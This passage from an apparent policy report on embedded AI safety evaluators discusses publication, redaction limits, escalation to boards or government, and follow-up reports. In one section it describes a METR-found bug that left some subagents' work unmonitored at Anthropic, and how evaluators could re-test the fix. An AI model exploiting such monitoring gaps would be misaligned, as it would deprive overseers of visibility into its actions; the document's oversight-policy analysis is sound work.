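An embedded evaluator has no certificate to withhold from a frontier developer, and the White House Accord doesn't create one. Duball describes the accord as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Whether the developer corrects a problem therefore depends largely on who learns about it and what they can do.

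Developers sometimes act quickly without formal pressure. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug, found by METR, that had left the work of some subagents (agents that other agents start) unmonitored. This fix was a correction; corrective action would also require finding out why the monitoring had missed these subagents and whether the same cause had left other gaps. METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had declined to fix the bug.

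#### Publication and redaction

Evaluators could publish nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary or a detailed report. Publishing nothing protects the developer best and may persuade more companies to take part, but it puts no public pressure on them to fix anything. A bare statement may be worse than publishing nothing if readers assume the developer passed. A summary is quicker to prepare than a detailed report and reveals fewer secrets, but the evaluator and developer may disagree about what to include. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it revealed a serious weakness.

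The detailed reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend would let readers judge the evidence. They would also take more work and increase the risk of revealing a vulnerability before the developer has fixed it. Evaluators could reduce that risk by withholding the technical details until the vulnerability is fixed.

The developer's right to redact needs firm limits. Dario Amodei has proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a lot, since almost any bad safety finding may affect sales. The terms of the investigation at OpenAI were looser and let the company redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms.

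#### Escalation to the board or government

Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, take formal responsibility for responding to the findings. This prevents the team under assessment from ignoring them. But the senior employee may also want to play down the findings, or may lack the authority to delay a profitable model.

Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Like the reviewer at a certification body, its members did not do the original work, but they belong to the organisation under assessment, so they need enough independence to overrule its management.

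Evaluators could turn to a government body as a last resort, for example when the developer ignores an imminent threat to safety. That body may have powers to investigate and order repairs that evaluators lack. The main objection is that developers may refuse to host evaluators who could report them. Charnock and colleagues accept that this step will be difficult to establish while assessments are voluntary, and they don't specify which findings should trigger escalation. The agreement should specify these before the work starts, because after a damaging finding the developer has an incentive to argue that it falls below the threshold. It should also preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers, in case the agreed route fails.

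#### Follow-up reports

The paper also asks developers to publish a response to each report, followed by regular progress updates. The response should say which recommendations they will adopt, how and by when, and why they reject the others. It resembles the plan Norvale had to submit, except that nobody has to approve it. Developers should be free to reject a recommendation, since evaluators can be wrong or propose a fix that creates a new risk, but publishing the reasons lets outsiders judge whether the refusal is justified.

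A progress update, like a retraining course, can be superficial. A company that says "We have strengthened our monitoring" may have installed a new system or only added a slide to its staff induction. Evaluators who remain at the company can repeat the original attack to check the fix, and publish the result. For example, if METR returned to Anthropic, it could start a new set of subagents and see whether the monitoring system recorded what they did.
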